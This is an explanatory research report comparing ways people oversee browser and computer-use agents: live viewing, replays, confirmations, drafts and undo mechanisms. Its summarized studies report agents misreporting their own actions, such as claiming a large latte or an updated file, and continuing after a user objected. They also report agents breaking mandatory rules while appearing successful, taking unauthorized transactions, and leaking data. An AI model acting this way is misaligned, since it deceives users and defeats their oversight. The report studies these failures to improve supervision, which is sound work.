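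Participants watched a recording, which was easier than supervising a live agent in some ways and harder in others. They didn't have to sit through Operator's long pauses, and pausing the video froze the agent, so they could take as long as they liked to decide. But they couldn't scroll, open a product page or take over. If Operator didn't scroll through the terms box, the hidden clause never came into view, and the only clue was that the agent hadn't read it. The tasks also used a fictional identity, so participants had no money or personal data at stake. Given these differences, the study doesn't show whether people would catch more or less with a live agent.

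### Four croissants

In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) observed people following a live agent. The 14 participants, recruited at a large technology company, spent half an hour designing how a web agent should communicate with its user. They then tried their designs on a popular coffee chain's website, using a real account with payment details attached. The agent's messages appeared in a chat panel next to the page.

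The participants were testing their own designs, so they had good reason to watch closely, and Liang and colleagues describe them as "very attentive" to the page and the chat. Seven of the 14 still missed quick or subtle actions, such as an item going into the cart, and could not accurately recall what the agent had done. One expected a single item in the cart and was surprised to find four on the way to checkout. Another, who had switched off the markers that show where on the page the agent is about to act, didn't realize that the agent had added four croissants.

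Seven participants also lost track of more basic facts, such as whether the agent was running, had stopped, had hit an error or was waiting for them. Seven found it hard to process the page and the chat at the same time. One said the hardest part was trying to keep up with both the page on the left and what the agent was thinking.

Participants tried two ways to cope, and neither worked well. Seven paused the agent to catch up, but four of them also missed actions, though they may have started pausing because they had missed something. One participant stopped following the chat and watched only the page but missed actions too, so a divided screen can't be the whole explanation. A browser agent can change a cart with one click, and the only visible change on the page may be a small number going from 1 to 2.

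One participant asked for a large latte, and the agent put a medium in the cart but stated in its reasoning that it had added a large. A user who read only the reasoning would have had no reason to doubt it. The live view at least showed the actual order to anyone who looked closely.

This study suggests that attentive people miss things, but it can't establish how much they miss because Liang and colleagues don't report how many errors the agents made. Some participants who recalled an action inaccurately may have noticed it and forgotten it a minute later. Participants also had other work to do, as they were thinking aloud and judging their designs under time pressure. Still, distraction by email or television can't explain the missed croissant error. In terms of the four conditions from the start of this report, the error was visible and the person was looking but did not notice it. *AI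 Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper, argues more generally that real-time observation can help people spot mistakes early but often demands more than they can keep up with.

### What gives an error away?

Viewers seem to react mainly when the agent visibly departs from what they expect. Tang and colleagues found that participants typically stepped in at the first sign of unexpected behavior. Most of Liang and colleagues' participants used the stop or pause button, usually once they realized that the agent had run into an error. Huq and colleagues recorded similar corrections, including one where the agent had chosen a location filter from a drop-down menu before it had finished searching for the product. Some of their participants stopped the agent before anything went wrong, especially when they were repeating a task because of earlier mistakes, since they had seen the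 agent fail and knew what to look for.

Records of corrections leave out errors that nobody noticed, so they make viewers look better than they are. Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects in their experiment with a coding agent, which let them count both the errors people caught and those they missed. Participants often missed silent defects but readily identified faulty code when it failed a visible check. Reviewing code is different from watching a browser, but the same distinction would explain much of what browser viewers catch and miss. An agent looks broken when it clicks a dead button six times, but it appears to be making progress when it accepts a data-sharing clause.

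This also helps explain why people, whether working alone or supervising an agent, most often missed the dark patterns that resemble normal business on the web. People are used to creating accounts and agreeing to terms, so they see nothing unexpected when the agent does the same. An extra pack of paper towels is unexpected, but people only see it if they look at the cart.

Noticing an error may still not be enough to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 cases in which interaction between people and AI agents failed. In 60 of them (about 9 percent), the user could see that something was wrong but had no meaningful opportunity to stop the action before it took effect. One cause was that the agent completed a consequential action without pausing for approval. In another 42 cases, the user's intervention or the handover between user and agent broke down. In 25 of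 those, the agent received the user's objection but carried on, sometimes making matters worse.

These cases cover many kinds of agent, and most users had no live view. All of them are failures, so they can't show how often people intervene successfully. But they describe a problem that Tang and colleagues' study could not capture, because its participants watched a video that they could always pause in time, and the recorded agent had no way to refuse.

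### Fewer problems, or better corrections?

A later experiment by some of the same researchers compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*). The strategies, some of which were based on a plan, differed in how they structured delegation to the agent and how closely they kept the user engaged.

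The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often users were exposed to problematic actions than whether they could correct those actions once visible. The agent took fewer problematic actions with plan-based strategies, but when it did take one, users were not correspondingly better at stepping in.

A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose an agent takes a problematic action in 20 out of 100 tasks, and the person watching corrects 40 percent of them, leaving 12 uncorrected. If agreeing on a plan beforehand halves the number of problematic actions to 10, and viewers still correct 40 percent, only 6 remain. To achieve the same result by watching alone, viewers would have to correct 14 of the original 20, or 70 percent. Judging by the croissant and consent-box cases, they would probably struggle to correct that many.

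Correction rates are hard to compare across strategies, however, because the errors differ. A plan may remove the misunderstandings that a viewer would have spotted most easily, such as an agent shopping at the wrong store. The remaining errors would then be harder to catch, but a user who has just read the plan knows what the agent is supposed to do next, which should make departures from it easier to see. An unchanged correction rate could therefore hide an improvement in how well people supervise. The result is stronger evidence that planning reduces errors than that it has no effect on supervision.

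Participants rated no strategy best on every measure. Chen and colleagues found the clearest differences in trust, and those depended on the context. Participants' accounts suggested that to intervene, they needed the right controls and also had to recognize, while the agent was still working, that a risky moment called for their judgment. For example, when an agent ticks a box to allow substitutions in a grocery order, the user can see the box and could press the stop button, but the box looks like any other form field, so nothing signals that the choice needs their judgment.

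## Does watching reveal errors that the finished result hides?

Watching can reveal errors that the finished result hides, such as a consent box that the agent left ticked. A full recording of the agent's browser would show the same errors afterwards, so in principle the live view's only advantage is that the user can act sooner. In practice, the live view may also help users catch errors they would otherwise miss, because a result that looks right gives them little reason to open a recording.

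### Result, process and factual errors

A result error is visible in what the agent delivers. If a user asks for a hotel on 15 May and the agent books 14 May, the confirmation shows the wrong date, so the user can find the error without having watched the agent.

A process error leaves the result looking right to the user. For example, the agent might open a working account but leave the data-sharing box ticked, buy a kettle without opening the page for a cheaper one, or enter the user's details on a reseller's site instead of the official one.

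A factual error shows up only when someone checks the answer against another source. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed one AI user who discovered that an AI had cited an article that did not exist. Watching an agent type such a reference wouldn't help, because a false title looks like a real one.

| Error | Group | In the result? | In the live view? | In a full recording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
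| Hotel booked for the wrong date | Result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consent box left ticked | Process | No | Yes, if the box is in view | Yes, if the box was in view |
| Cheaper option never opened | Process | No | Partly, from the pages the agent does open | Partly, for the same reason |
| Details entered on the wrong site | Process | Usually not | Yes, in the address bar | Yes, in the address bar |
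| Cited article doesn't exist | Factual | No | No | No |

A live view is better than the finished result only for detecting process errors, and the number of these depends partly on what the agent reports. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to find the cheapest apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park. The reader would miss this mistake if the answer gave only a street address, but would see it if the answer also named the city. Developers can therefore turn some process errors into result errors by making the agent state where it searched and what it assumed.

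### How often does a good result hide a bad process?

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls it "corrupt success" when an agent reaches the correct end state while breaking a mandatory rule.

Errors can be common even in runs that reach the right result. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act as advocates for patients, 921 of 1,974 runs reached every required outcome, but 254 of those broke at least one procedural rule. That share rose from 11 percent on easy cases to 45 percent on hard ones. Claude Opus 5, the model that completed the most cases, broke a rule in 36 percent of its complete runs, compared with 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

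These rates probably don't carry over to shopping or booking, where fewer formal rules apply. A live view also wouldn't have exposed all the violations. In 164 of the 254 runs, the agent lacked a necessary permission, and a viewer could spot the problem only by knowing that the step required permission.

For web agents, researchers usually look for such problems in stored runs. The six experts who labeled runs for *AgentRewardBench* (2025) reviewed screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning, and recorded side effects separately from success. Users can notice some side effects without a trace, such as receiving several irrelevant products. Others are harder to anticipate. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that enrolls the user in a service nobody requested. It argues that a checklist written before the task can't cover every such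 case, so it uses a separate pass over the stored run. A user who compares the result only with the original request may also miss the extra service, because the request didn't mention it.

Users can also object to the process when the agent has made no mistake. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 students used an agent for five everyday tasks, including an email to a professor. They regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them the action first, even when they rated the output as successful.

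### An unticked box at the aquarium

The most direct evidence that a live view can expose a process error is one person's experience, described in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues. The paper reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft prototype. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

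In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could check them however they liked. Seven used the live view and seven used stored screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Washington residents pay a different price, but the website shows it only after the visitor ticks a box. The agent left the box unticked and so treated the family as non-residents.

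Two of the 12 participants noticed the error, one after a prompt from Magentic-UI and the other by happening to watch at the right moment. Both then asked for resident prices, which the agent failed to provide. Watching therefore revealed the error but did not lead to a correct answer. One line in the answer about where the family lived would have informed all 12 participants.

Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task were wrong. Most often, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three of the people affected noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't on the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

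The pizza task went better, with one wrong order in nine. In that case the agent's log listed three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held two. This was a result error that anyone could have found by looking at the cart, but the participant read the log and believed it. A stored trace is more useful for checking an agent's work when it includes screenshots of the page as well as the agent's own description.

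### Can people find the errors in a trace?

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first, to imagine returning to a finished task and having to decide whether the answer was correct. The researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

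Participants recognized wrong answers in 39 percent of cases with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the list. The ranking is tentative because each summary came with different tasks. The list also took the longest to use, at almost nine minutes per task.

Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A live view shows a series of sensible-looking pages, so it could reassure people in the same way. Watching the process helps people catch errors only if they check the details of each step.

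The third study, with 12 new participants, tested a design that combined the list with the full trace. Selecting a requirement took the user to the matching text and highlighted part of a screenshot. Participants used Magentic-UI's existing trace for comparison. Each person judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

| Measure | Existing trace | New design |
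|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% (35 of 48) | 77.1% (37 of 48) |
| Wrong answers recognized | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when recognizing a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the new design, people found errors about 41 seconds faster, but they didn't find more of them. The two extra correct judgments came from people accepting right answers they would otherwise have rejected. The design also made people more confident when they missed an error, which is worrying in a tool meant to support checking.

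The study had 12 participants, so all of these effects are uncertain. The 95 percent interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, and the interval for time saved on the errors participants found barely includes zero. Neither design included the live browser. Participants could also use their own browsers, and many redid the task, which may have hidden a difference between the designs.

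Two similar experiments had somewhat more hopeful results. Zhang and colleagues had 14 people check finished web tasks with HANSEL, which reopens the pages the agent relied on with the agent's filters and searches still in place. Among correct submissions, the average time fell from 168 to 130 seconds with HANSEL. When the agent's answer was wrong, people submitted the right one in 68 percent of trials with HANSEL and 61 percent without it, a difference of two trials out of 28.

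*PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested 92 students and did find a clear gain in accuracy. On tasks with several steps, accuracy rose from 76 to 88 percent when the tool attached highlighted evidence to each step. Across all tasks, students still misjudged 30 percent of wrong answers with the evidence, compared with 40 percent without it. The smaller studies may therefore have missed a real improvement. The times reported in *PageGuide* are less reliable, because the overall average is lower than the average for either type of task.

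### Errors that stay in the finished work

People also miss errors that are fully present in the result. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with short Python tasks, the 36 participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects that the automatic checks had missed. The share they fixed varied from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another.

In the first round, participants were almost as confident when they didn't fix the defect as when they did, averaging 4.12 and 4.30 out of 5. Of the 43 participant-task pairs in which the defect remained, 34 had a confidence rating of 4 or 5. Time was a better sign of whether participants had dealt with the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they had and 5.8 minutes on the others.

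In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required automatic test, but many checked the wrong thing. They examined a risk connected to the task's requirements in 40 cases, produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in 35, and recognized the defect in 30. For example, one billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

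The percentages don't apply directly to browsing. Participants could read the code and run it as often as they liked, whereas a user can't keep booking a hotel to test the result. On the other hand, most people can understand a wrong date more easily than a fault in refund logic. The finding about confidence probably does apply, since the aquarium researchers saw something similar with web tasks. Using the existing trace, their participants rated their confidence at an average of 3.54 out of 7 when they recognized a wrong answer and 3.64 when they accepted one. A user's confidence in their own check is therefore weak evidence that the result is right, whether they watched the agent or read its output.

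### What do users say they overlook?

Users' reports, like records of their corrections, leave out errors that nobody noticed. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and identified 6,623 descriptions of an agent departing from what its user expected. In about 10 percent of these, the agent misreported its own actions. One user later found that the agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so.

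The researchers also asked 73 experienced users to rate 23 types of failure. Users generally rated the more severe failures as harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Severe failures they thought people would struggle to notice included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential action without asking, and misreporting an action.

These are opinions about scenarios, not counts of missed errors. People may rate a failure as severe partly because they imagine it happening unseen, and those who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice. The posts also came mainly from communities interested in coding or in running models themselves. Still, the misreporting cases and the pizza order both suggest that users need evidence that doesn't come from the agent's own summary. Mittal and colleagues recommend screenshots or short video replays but did not test either.

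### Live view or replay?

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, compares three ways to oversee an agent. Post-hoc auditing reconstructs the agent's actions once it has finished, real-time monitoring follows the agent while it works, and steering sets its instructions and limits beforehand. The comparison draws on fieldwork with coding agents in a biology laboratory and does not measure how many errors each method catches.

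One laboratory case shows that an audit can find a process error that the result hides. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. Nobody had watched the agent work, and the team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how it had reached its answer.

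If the agent picks a kettle without comparing prices and it happens to be the cheapest, the user has lost nothing. But skipping the comparison will probably cost money on a later order, and a user who checks only results won't discover the problem until then.

Auditing takes effort. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. They consider real-time monitoring harder, because the user has to interpret the same information before the agent moves on. Steering avoids some of this work, since a user who tells the agent to buy only from the official site doesn't have to watch for resellers. But the user has to foresee the problem, and few people would think to mention a residency box they had never seen.

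A continuous video of the browser contains everything the live view showed, and the user can pause it, rewind it and skip the dull parts. In 96 web tasks that Zhang and colleagues analyzed, the agent took about 12 steps on average, and only three of them contained evidence needed to check the answer. A live viewer would have had to watch the other nine too. Those nine might still include a side effect, such as a ticked box, so a replay that keeps only the evidence for the answer would save time but could hide errors in how the agent did the task.

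Many action traces are less complete than a video. Magentic-UI took screenshots at intervals. For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had to retake some by hand because the page hadn't loaded in the original or the agent had used text further down the page. A trace like that could miss an address that appears briefly during a redirect, but an attentive live viewer might see it.

The stronger argument for live viewing is that people can notice an error without first having a reason to check for one. In the aquarium study, several participants checked the details only when something in the output seemed unlikely or wrong. A process error doesn't make the output look wrong, so people may never open the recording, even if it contains the evidence. A live viewer still has to be looking at the right moment.

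A replay also can't prevent the errors it shows. If the agent sends the user's details to a reseller and the user finds out an hour later, they can only limit the damage.

### Comparing the methods on the same tasks

No published study appears to have compared live viewing, replay and result review on the same tasks. The trace experiments tested different ways of reviewing finished work. In *ReUseIt* (2025), participants explained why web agents had succeeded or failed, but each task came with a screen recording, a notification and a list of steps, so the recording's separate effect is unknown. The supervisors in the dark-pattern experiment saw only a recording.

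A suitable experiment would start with a set of recorded agent runs. Some would contain a result error, some a process error and some a factual error, and a good share would contain no error. Each participant would see a given run in only one of three ways:

- the finished result alone
- the finished result with a replay they could open
- the run at its original speed with a working stop button, followed by the result

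Using the same runs would expose everyone to the same errors. The researchers would measure how many errors participants found, how often participants rejected good work, and how much time participants spent, including time watching. The researchers would also record whether live viewers pressed stop before the agent completed the harmful step, to distinguish noticing an error from preventing it.

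Half of the participants should be told to check carefully. The other half should have emails to answer at the same time and be free to watch or open the replay, as they would be at home.

The study would need to be much larger than the existing ones. To tell a detection rate of 60 percent from one of 75 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, researchers would need about 150 judgments of process errors for each method, compared with the 24 wrong answers per design in the third trace study. They would need more if each person made several judgments, and they would need separate samples of that size for careful and distracted participants.

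Comparing those two halves would give the most useful result. Suppose careful participants found as many process errors in the replay as in the live view, but distracted participants rarely opened the replay. The recording would then contain enough information, and the remaining problem would be getting people to look at it.

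## Which actions cannot wait until the task is finished?

Some actions do their harm before anyone can review the result. An agent may send an email to the wrong person, give the user's home address to an unfamiliar website, or delete the only copy of a file. These cases supply the best argument for watching an agent live:

1. Nobody can undo some of the actions that agents take.
2. A user who reviews the finished result learns of these actions too late.
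3. A user who is watching can stop them in time.
4. So watching prevents harm that result review cannot.

Each premise is true of some actions, and the conclusion follows for those. But agents often act too quickly for a viewer to stop them. When an agent is slow enough to stop, a confirmation request or a saved draft usually gives the same protection and takes much less of the user's time.

### What makes an action irreversible?

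Researchers define irreversible actions differently. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise work in progress, classes an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensation would cost too much. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) classes an action as irreversible if the software running the agent can't restore the earlier state on its own. A refundable order is therefore reversible under the first definition but irreversible under the second, because the shop has to accept the return.

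*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever acted must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. If any condition fails, the best available outcome may be compensation, such as a refund. The paper always treats intended disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it.

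The answer also depends on when the user finds out. The table applies cost, time and control to four common cases.

| Action | Who controls the undo? | How long does it stay possible? | What does it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email sent to the wrong person | Nobody, once the recipient has read it | Until the message leaves the user's mail service | An apology, which doesn't take the information back |
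| Home address given to a reseller | The reseller, who may have passed it on | The user can ask for deletion at any time but can't check it | Possibly years of unwanted contact |
| Refundable order | The shop | Until the return deadline | Postage and some time |
| Label removed from many emails | The user | As long as a record shows which emails had it | Minutes with the record, hours of sorting without it |

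How serious an action is doesn't depend only on whether it can be undone. An email that gives a colleague the wrong time for lunch can't be unsent, but a second email fixes the problem. A large transfer to the wrong account can be serious even if the bank eventually gets the money back.

### Five errors in a hundred tasks

OpenAI's January 2025 test of Operator shows that agents can make errors of this kind on everyday tasks. Without its safeguards, the model made 13 errors on 100 prompts. Eight were easy to reverse, and OpenAI described the other five as "to some degree, irreversible or possibly severe". Irreversibility and severity are different problems, and the five errors don't all support the argument for watching live.

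Only the email to the wrong recipient was probably irreversible as soon as it happened. The user could correct the medication reminder in seconds if they checked it before the dose was due. A quick check might also have let the user change the food order in time. The user could restore the email labels removed in the two bulk actions if a record showed which messages had carried them. A review straight after the task could therefore have limited the harm from up to four of the five errors.

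OpenAI also reported that confirmations cut the risk from model mistakes by about 90 percent, but didn't explain how it calculated this. The figure is close to the 92 percent of risky actions for which Operator asked permission in a separate test, so OpenAI may have assumed that users always catch the mistake when asked. If confirmations reduced the five more serious errors by the same proportion, about 0.5 per 100 tasks would remain.

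Those figures describe a model from early 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports newer figures from tests in simulated workplace applications such as email, messaging and sales software. OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy (written instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval). The table gives the percentage of unintended outcomes. "Data exfiltration" means private information left the place where it belonged.

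| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unintended outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized messages to others | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

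OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and easily confused files, so the rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use and can't replace the estimate of 0.5 per 100. But the results cast doubt on the idea that confirmations always remove 90 percent of the risk. The policy cut unintended outcomes by 57 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 12 percent for Astra, which already avoided most of them without it. It worked much better against unauthorized purchases than against leaks, which were no rarer for Astra with the policy than without it.

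### Is there time to stop the agent?

A viewer can stop an action only if its first visible sign appears early enough. Let W be the time from that sign to the moment the agent commits to the action. The viewer succeeds if

W > stream delay + noticing + deciding + stopping.

Suppose the stream delay, the time the picture takes to reach the user, is one second. An attentive user then takes five seconds to notice a problem, three to decide what to do and two to stop the agent. Stopping includes moving the mouse to the button, sending the command to the agent's browser and waiting for the agent to halt. These invented figures add up to 11 seconds.

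An email written by a slow agent passes the test because the viewer has time to stop it. After typing the wrong address, which is the first visible sign of the error, the agent takes five more steps: it clicks the subject line, types a subject, clicks the message field, types the message and clicks "send". Su and colleagues reported an average of 6.5 seconds per step for OSWorld, so W, the time from the wrong address to the click on "send", is about 33 seconds. That leaves the viewer 22 seconds to spare, enough to reread the address.

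A live view is too slow to stop a fast agent from submitting a web form. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra performed about three actions in roughly two seconds. If one batch types the user's home address into a reseller's form and submits it, W is less than two seconds. The stream delay and stopping the agent together take three seconds, so a viewer would be too late even if they noticed the mistake and decided what to do instantly.

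A viewer has no chance to stop some disclosures, such as the leak through a web address described earlier. Some websites also record what a visitor types before anyone presses "submit". On such a site, the agent has already disclosed an address it typed into a form by the time the viewer can read it there.

Faster agents make this condition harder to meet. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model and updated software completed tasks in the Mind2Web benchmark 1.9 times faster than the existing setup with GPT-5.6 Sol. If W shrank in the same proportion, the 33 seconds for the email would fall to about 17. That would still be enough for an attentive viewer, but not for one who took ten seconds longer to look up.

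When an agent pauses for confirmation, it waits as long as the user needs, so the time limit matters only for actions it takes without asking. For those actions, a stop button isn't enough by itself. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

### Sixty-seven hours for one error

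A user would have to watch for about 67 hours to prevent one serious error. This estimate starts from the 0.5 serious errors per 100 tasks that might remain after confirmations, and assumes that the user notices half of them and stops half of those in time. Watching would then prevent 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 errors per 100 tasks, or one per 800 tasks, at five minutes per task.

In general,

hours per averted error = hours per task ÷ (serious errors per task × share noticed × share of those stopped in time).

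If the user values their time at $20 an hour, 67 hours cost about $1,300. Constant watching is worth it only if the average serious error would do more damage than that. The threshold in an earlier example was only about half an hour of harm, but that was for an error in one of every 200 steps rather than a serious error in one of every 200 tasks.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes only what its first column describes and keeps the other starting figures.

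| Assumption | Tasks per averted error | Hours of watching |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 800 | 67 |
| No confirmations, so 5 serious errors per 100 tasks | 80 | 7 |
| User notices 80% and stops 80% of those in time | 313 | 26 |
| Only errors like the email count, so 0.1 per 100 tasks | 4,000 | 333 |
| Fast agent: 90 seconds per task, 10% stopped in time | 4,000 | 100 |
| Long tasks of 40 minutes | 800 | 533 |
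| User watches only one minute per task, when all the errors happen | 800 | 13 |

Watching an agent prevents ten times as many errors per hour when the agent doesn't ask for confirmation as when it does. A live view is therefore much more useful for an agent that acts without asking than for one that asks well.

A fast agent takes less time to watch, but in this example the user still spends more hours watching per averted error, because they so rarely stop an error in time. The 40-minute tasks are about as long as GPT-6 Astra's tasks in OpenAI's simulations on *OSWorld 2.0*. The 40-minute row is probably too pessimistic, since a longer task gives the agent more chances to go wrong. If serious errors rose in proportion to task length, the figure would return to 67 hours per averted error.

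In the last row, the user watches for a single minute, which takes less of the user's time than any other option except the one without confirmations. However, the user has to know in advance which minute matters, and they may not.

Chance alone makes the starting figure of five errors in 100 tasks very uncertain, since a standard 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 1.6 to 11 percent. Across that range, averting one error would take about 30 to 200 hours if everything else stayed the same. The assumption that users notice half of the remaining errors may also be generous. A viewer has a fair chance of seeing errors that remain because the agent never asked. But other errors remain because the user was asked and approved the mistake, and someone who missed a wrong date in a confirmation request could easily miss it in the live view too.

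The calculation leaves out minor errors, some of which a viewer would also prevent. But users can reverse these within a few minutes, so preventing them adds little unless they are common.

### Could the agent just ask?

One objection to constant watching is that irreversible actions are rare enough for the agent to ask for approval before each one. Anthropic analyzed 998,481 actions that agents took through its service for developers, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. At that rate, a task of 149 actions, GPT-6 Astra's average on *OSWorld 2.0*, would contain about one, and approving it would take far less attention than watching the whole task.

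The 0.8 percent figure is at best a rough guide to browser agents, because Claude classified the actions, nearly half of them were in software engineering, and some may have been simulations. A shopping or email agent probably sends and buys things more often than a coding agent does, but most of its steps are still searches, scrolls and clicks that change nothing important. OpenAI has designed its current cloud browser around this distinction. According to its instructions for users, ChatGPT asks in the chat before taking actions that could be hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or account commitment.

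The agent can ask about irreversible actions only if it recognizes them, and even specialists disagree about which actions are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 software tools that agents can use. Sufi then reviewed a sample with an AI system's help and rated 148 tools. Only 75 of these ratings matched the draft, and 67 placed the tool in a less reversible class. This wasn't an independent check, since Sufi helped create the scheme and mostly approved the AI's suggestions in batches. But many of the differences arose because it was hard to decide whether an outsider might see the result of an action.

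Steps that look harmless can also disclose information. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs to see where different rules would have required approval. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A rule requiring approval for every change to data would have paused 18 of those actions. The other 11 involved opening a web page, which looks like reading but can send private data to the page's owner. A rule that became stricter about web access after the agent had read data would have paused all 29. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, this rule would have required 1,904 approvals, nine more than the first rule. The researchers did not test whether users would have refused the harmful requests, and all the recordings came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

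Disclosure can also happen gradually. Suppose an agent is collecting car insurance quotes. It enters the user's postcode on one page, their date of birth on the next, and their job, mileage and medical conditions on later ones. Each answer is a normal part of getting a quote, so the agent may never reach a step that seems to need approval. By the time it has quotes from six companies, it has given each of them a detailed profile that the user might not have agreed to share.

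These cases show gaps in confirmations, but a live view fills only some of them. It doesn't stop leaks through web addresses. In the insurance example, the viewer sees each answer but has no obvious moment to object. Having the user say at the start which details the agent may share would be more useful.

Watching helps most when the user knows something the agent doesn't. For example, the user may recognize a site as a ticket reseller as soon as it opens, while the agent treats it as the official box office and starts typing the user's address. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it warned that the agent could type personal information into a form when the user didn't expect it to. The agent passed all eight of OpenAI's tests on tasks with a high risk of such mistakes. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because an agent that failed 30 percent of the time would still pass all eight about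 6 percent of the time.

### Drafts and delayed sending

A draft is often the simplest alternative to watching. The agent writes an email and leaves it in the drafts folder, and the user reads it and sends it when they have time. The user can then catch mistakes before the irreversible step. The same approach works for a completed form or a full shopping basket. The drawback is that the user has to finish the task, and the agent can't do anything that depends on a reply to the email.

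Delayed sending keeps the task automatic but lengthens W. Gmail, for example, can hold a message for up to 30 seconds after someone presses "send". If a fast agent writes and sends an email within two seconds, the delay gives an attentive viewer up to 32 seconds to cancel it, well over the 11 seconds in the earlier example. This delay does little for someone who isn't looking. An hour's delay with a notification would help that person more, because they could check the message without having watched the agent.

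Neither method prevents the agent from disclosing information while it is still working. A website that records text as the agent types will have the user's address even if the agent stops before submitting the form.

### Can the agent undo its mistakes?

Agents can seldom undo what they have done. If they reliably could, the case for watching them would be weaker. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back an agent's actions. Some of those could only correct the agent's own memory, so even fewer could reverse effects on the outside world, such as a payment or deletion.

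Developers usually have to prepare for an undo before the agent acts. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, gives each tool a step that saves whatever a later reversal will need. For example, the tool copies a database's contents before an agent deletes it. A similar step could have saved the list of emails whose labels Operator removed. *CoAgent* offers no reversal for external emails or payments, because a saved copy cannot bring them back.

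Even a good saved copy becomes less useful as time passes. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when an agent makes a mistake in a file and a person then edits it. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the person's work in all eight trials. A more careful method kept the person's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged for someone to resolve the conflict when they were on the same line.

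Whether an agent permanently destroys a half-written message by closing its tab can also depend on the browser. Waghmare and Sufi closed tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. The tested versions of Chromium and Firefox restored text in plain boxes, but Safari did not. All three lost text in a rich-text editor.

An undo button can also imply that it reverses more than it does. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an interface that shows which steps a rollback would restore and marks the effects it can't compensate for. The paper counts a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification as compensation. That may be enough for a meeting invitation, but it doesn't help much if the first message contained someone's salary.

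Agents can also try to repair harm that has no simple undo. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BackBench, 50 tasks that begin after an agent has caused a problem, such as lost files, exposed personal data or malicious programs. The agent has either 15 or 50 steps to respond.

In one task, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel instead of a private one for accountants. In the researchers' example of a recovery, the agent deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team can open the file, shares it in the right channel and tells the people concerned. These steps limit the damage, but any colleague who opened the spreadsheet in the meantime has seen the information.

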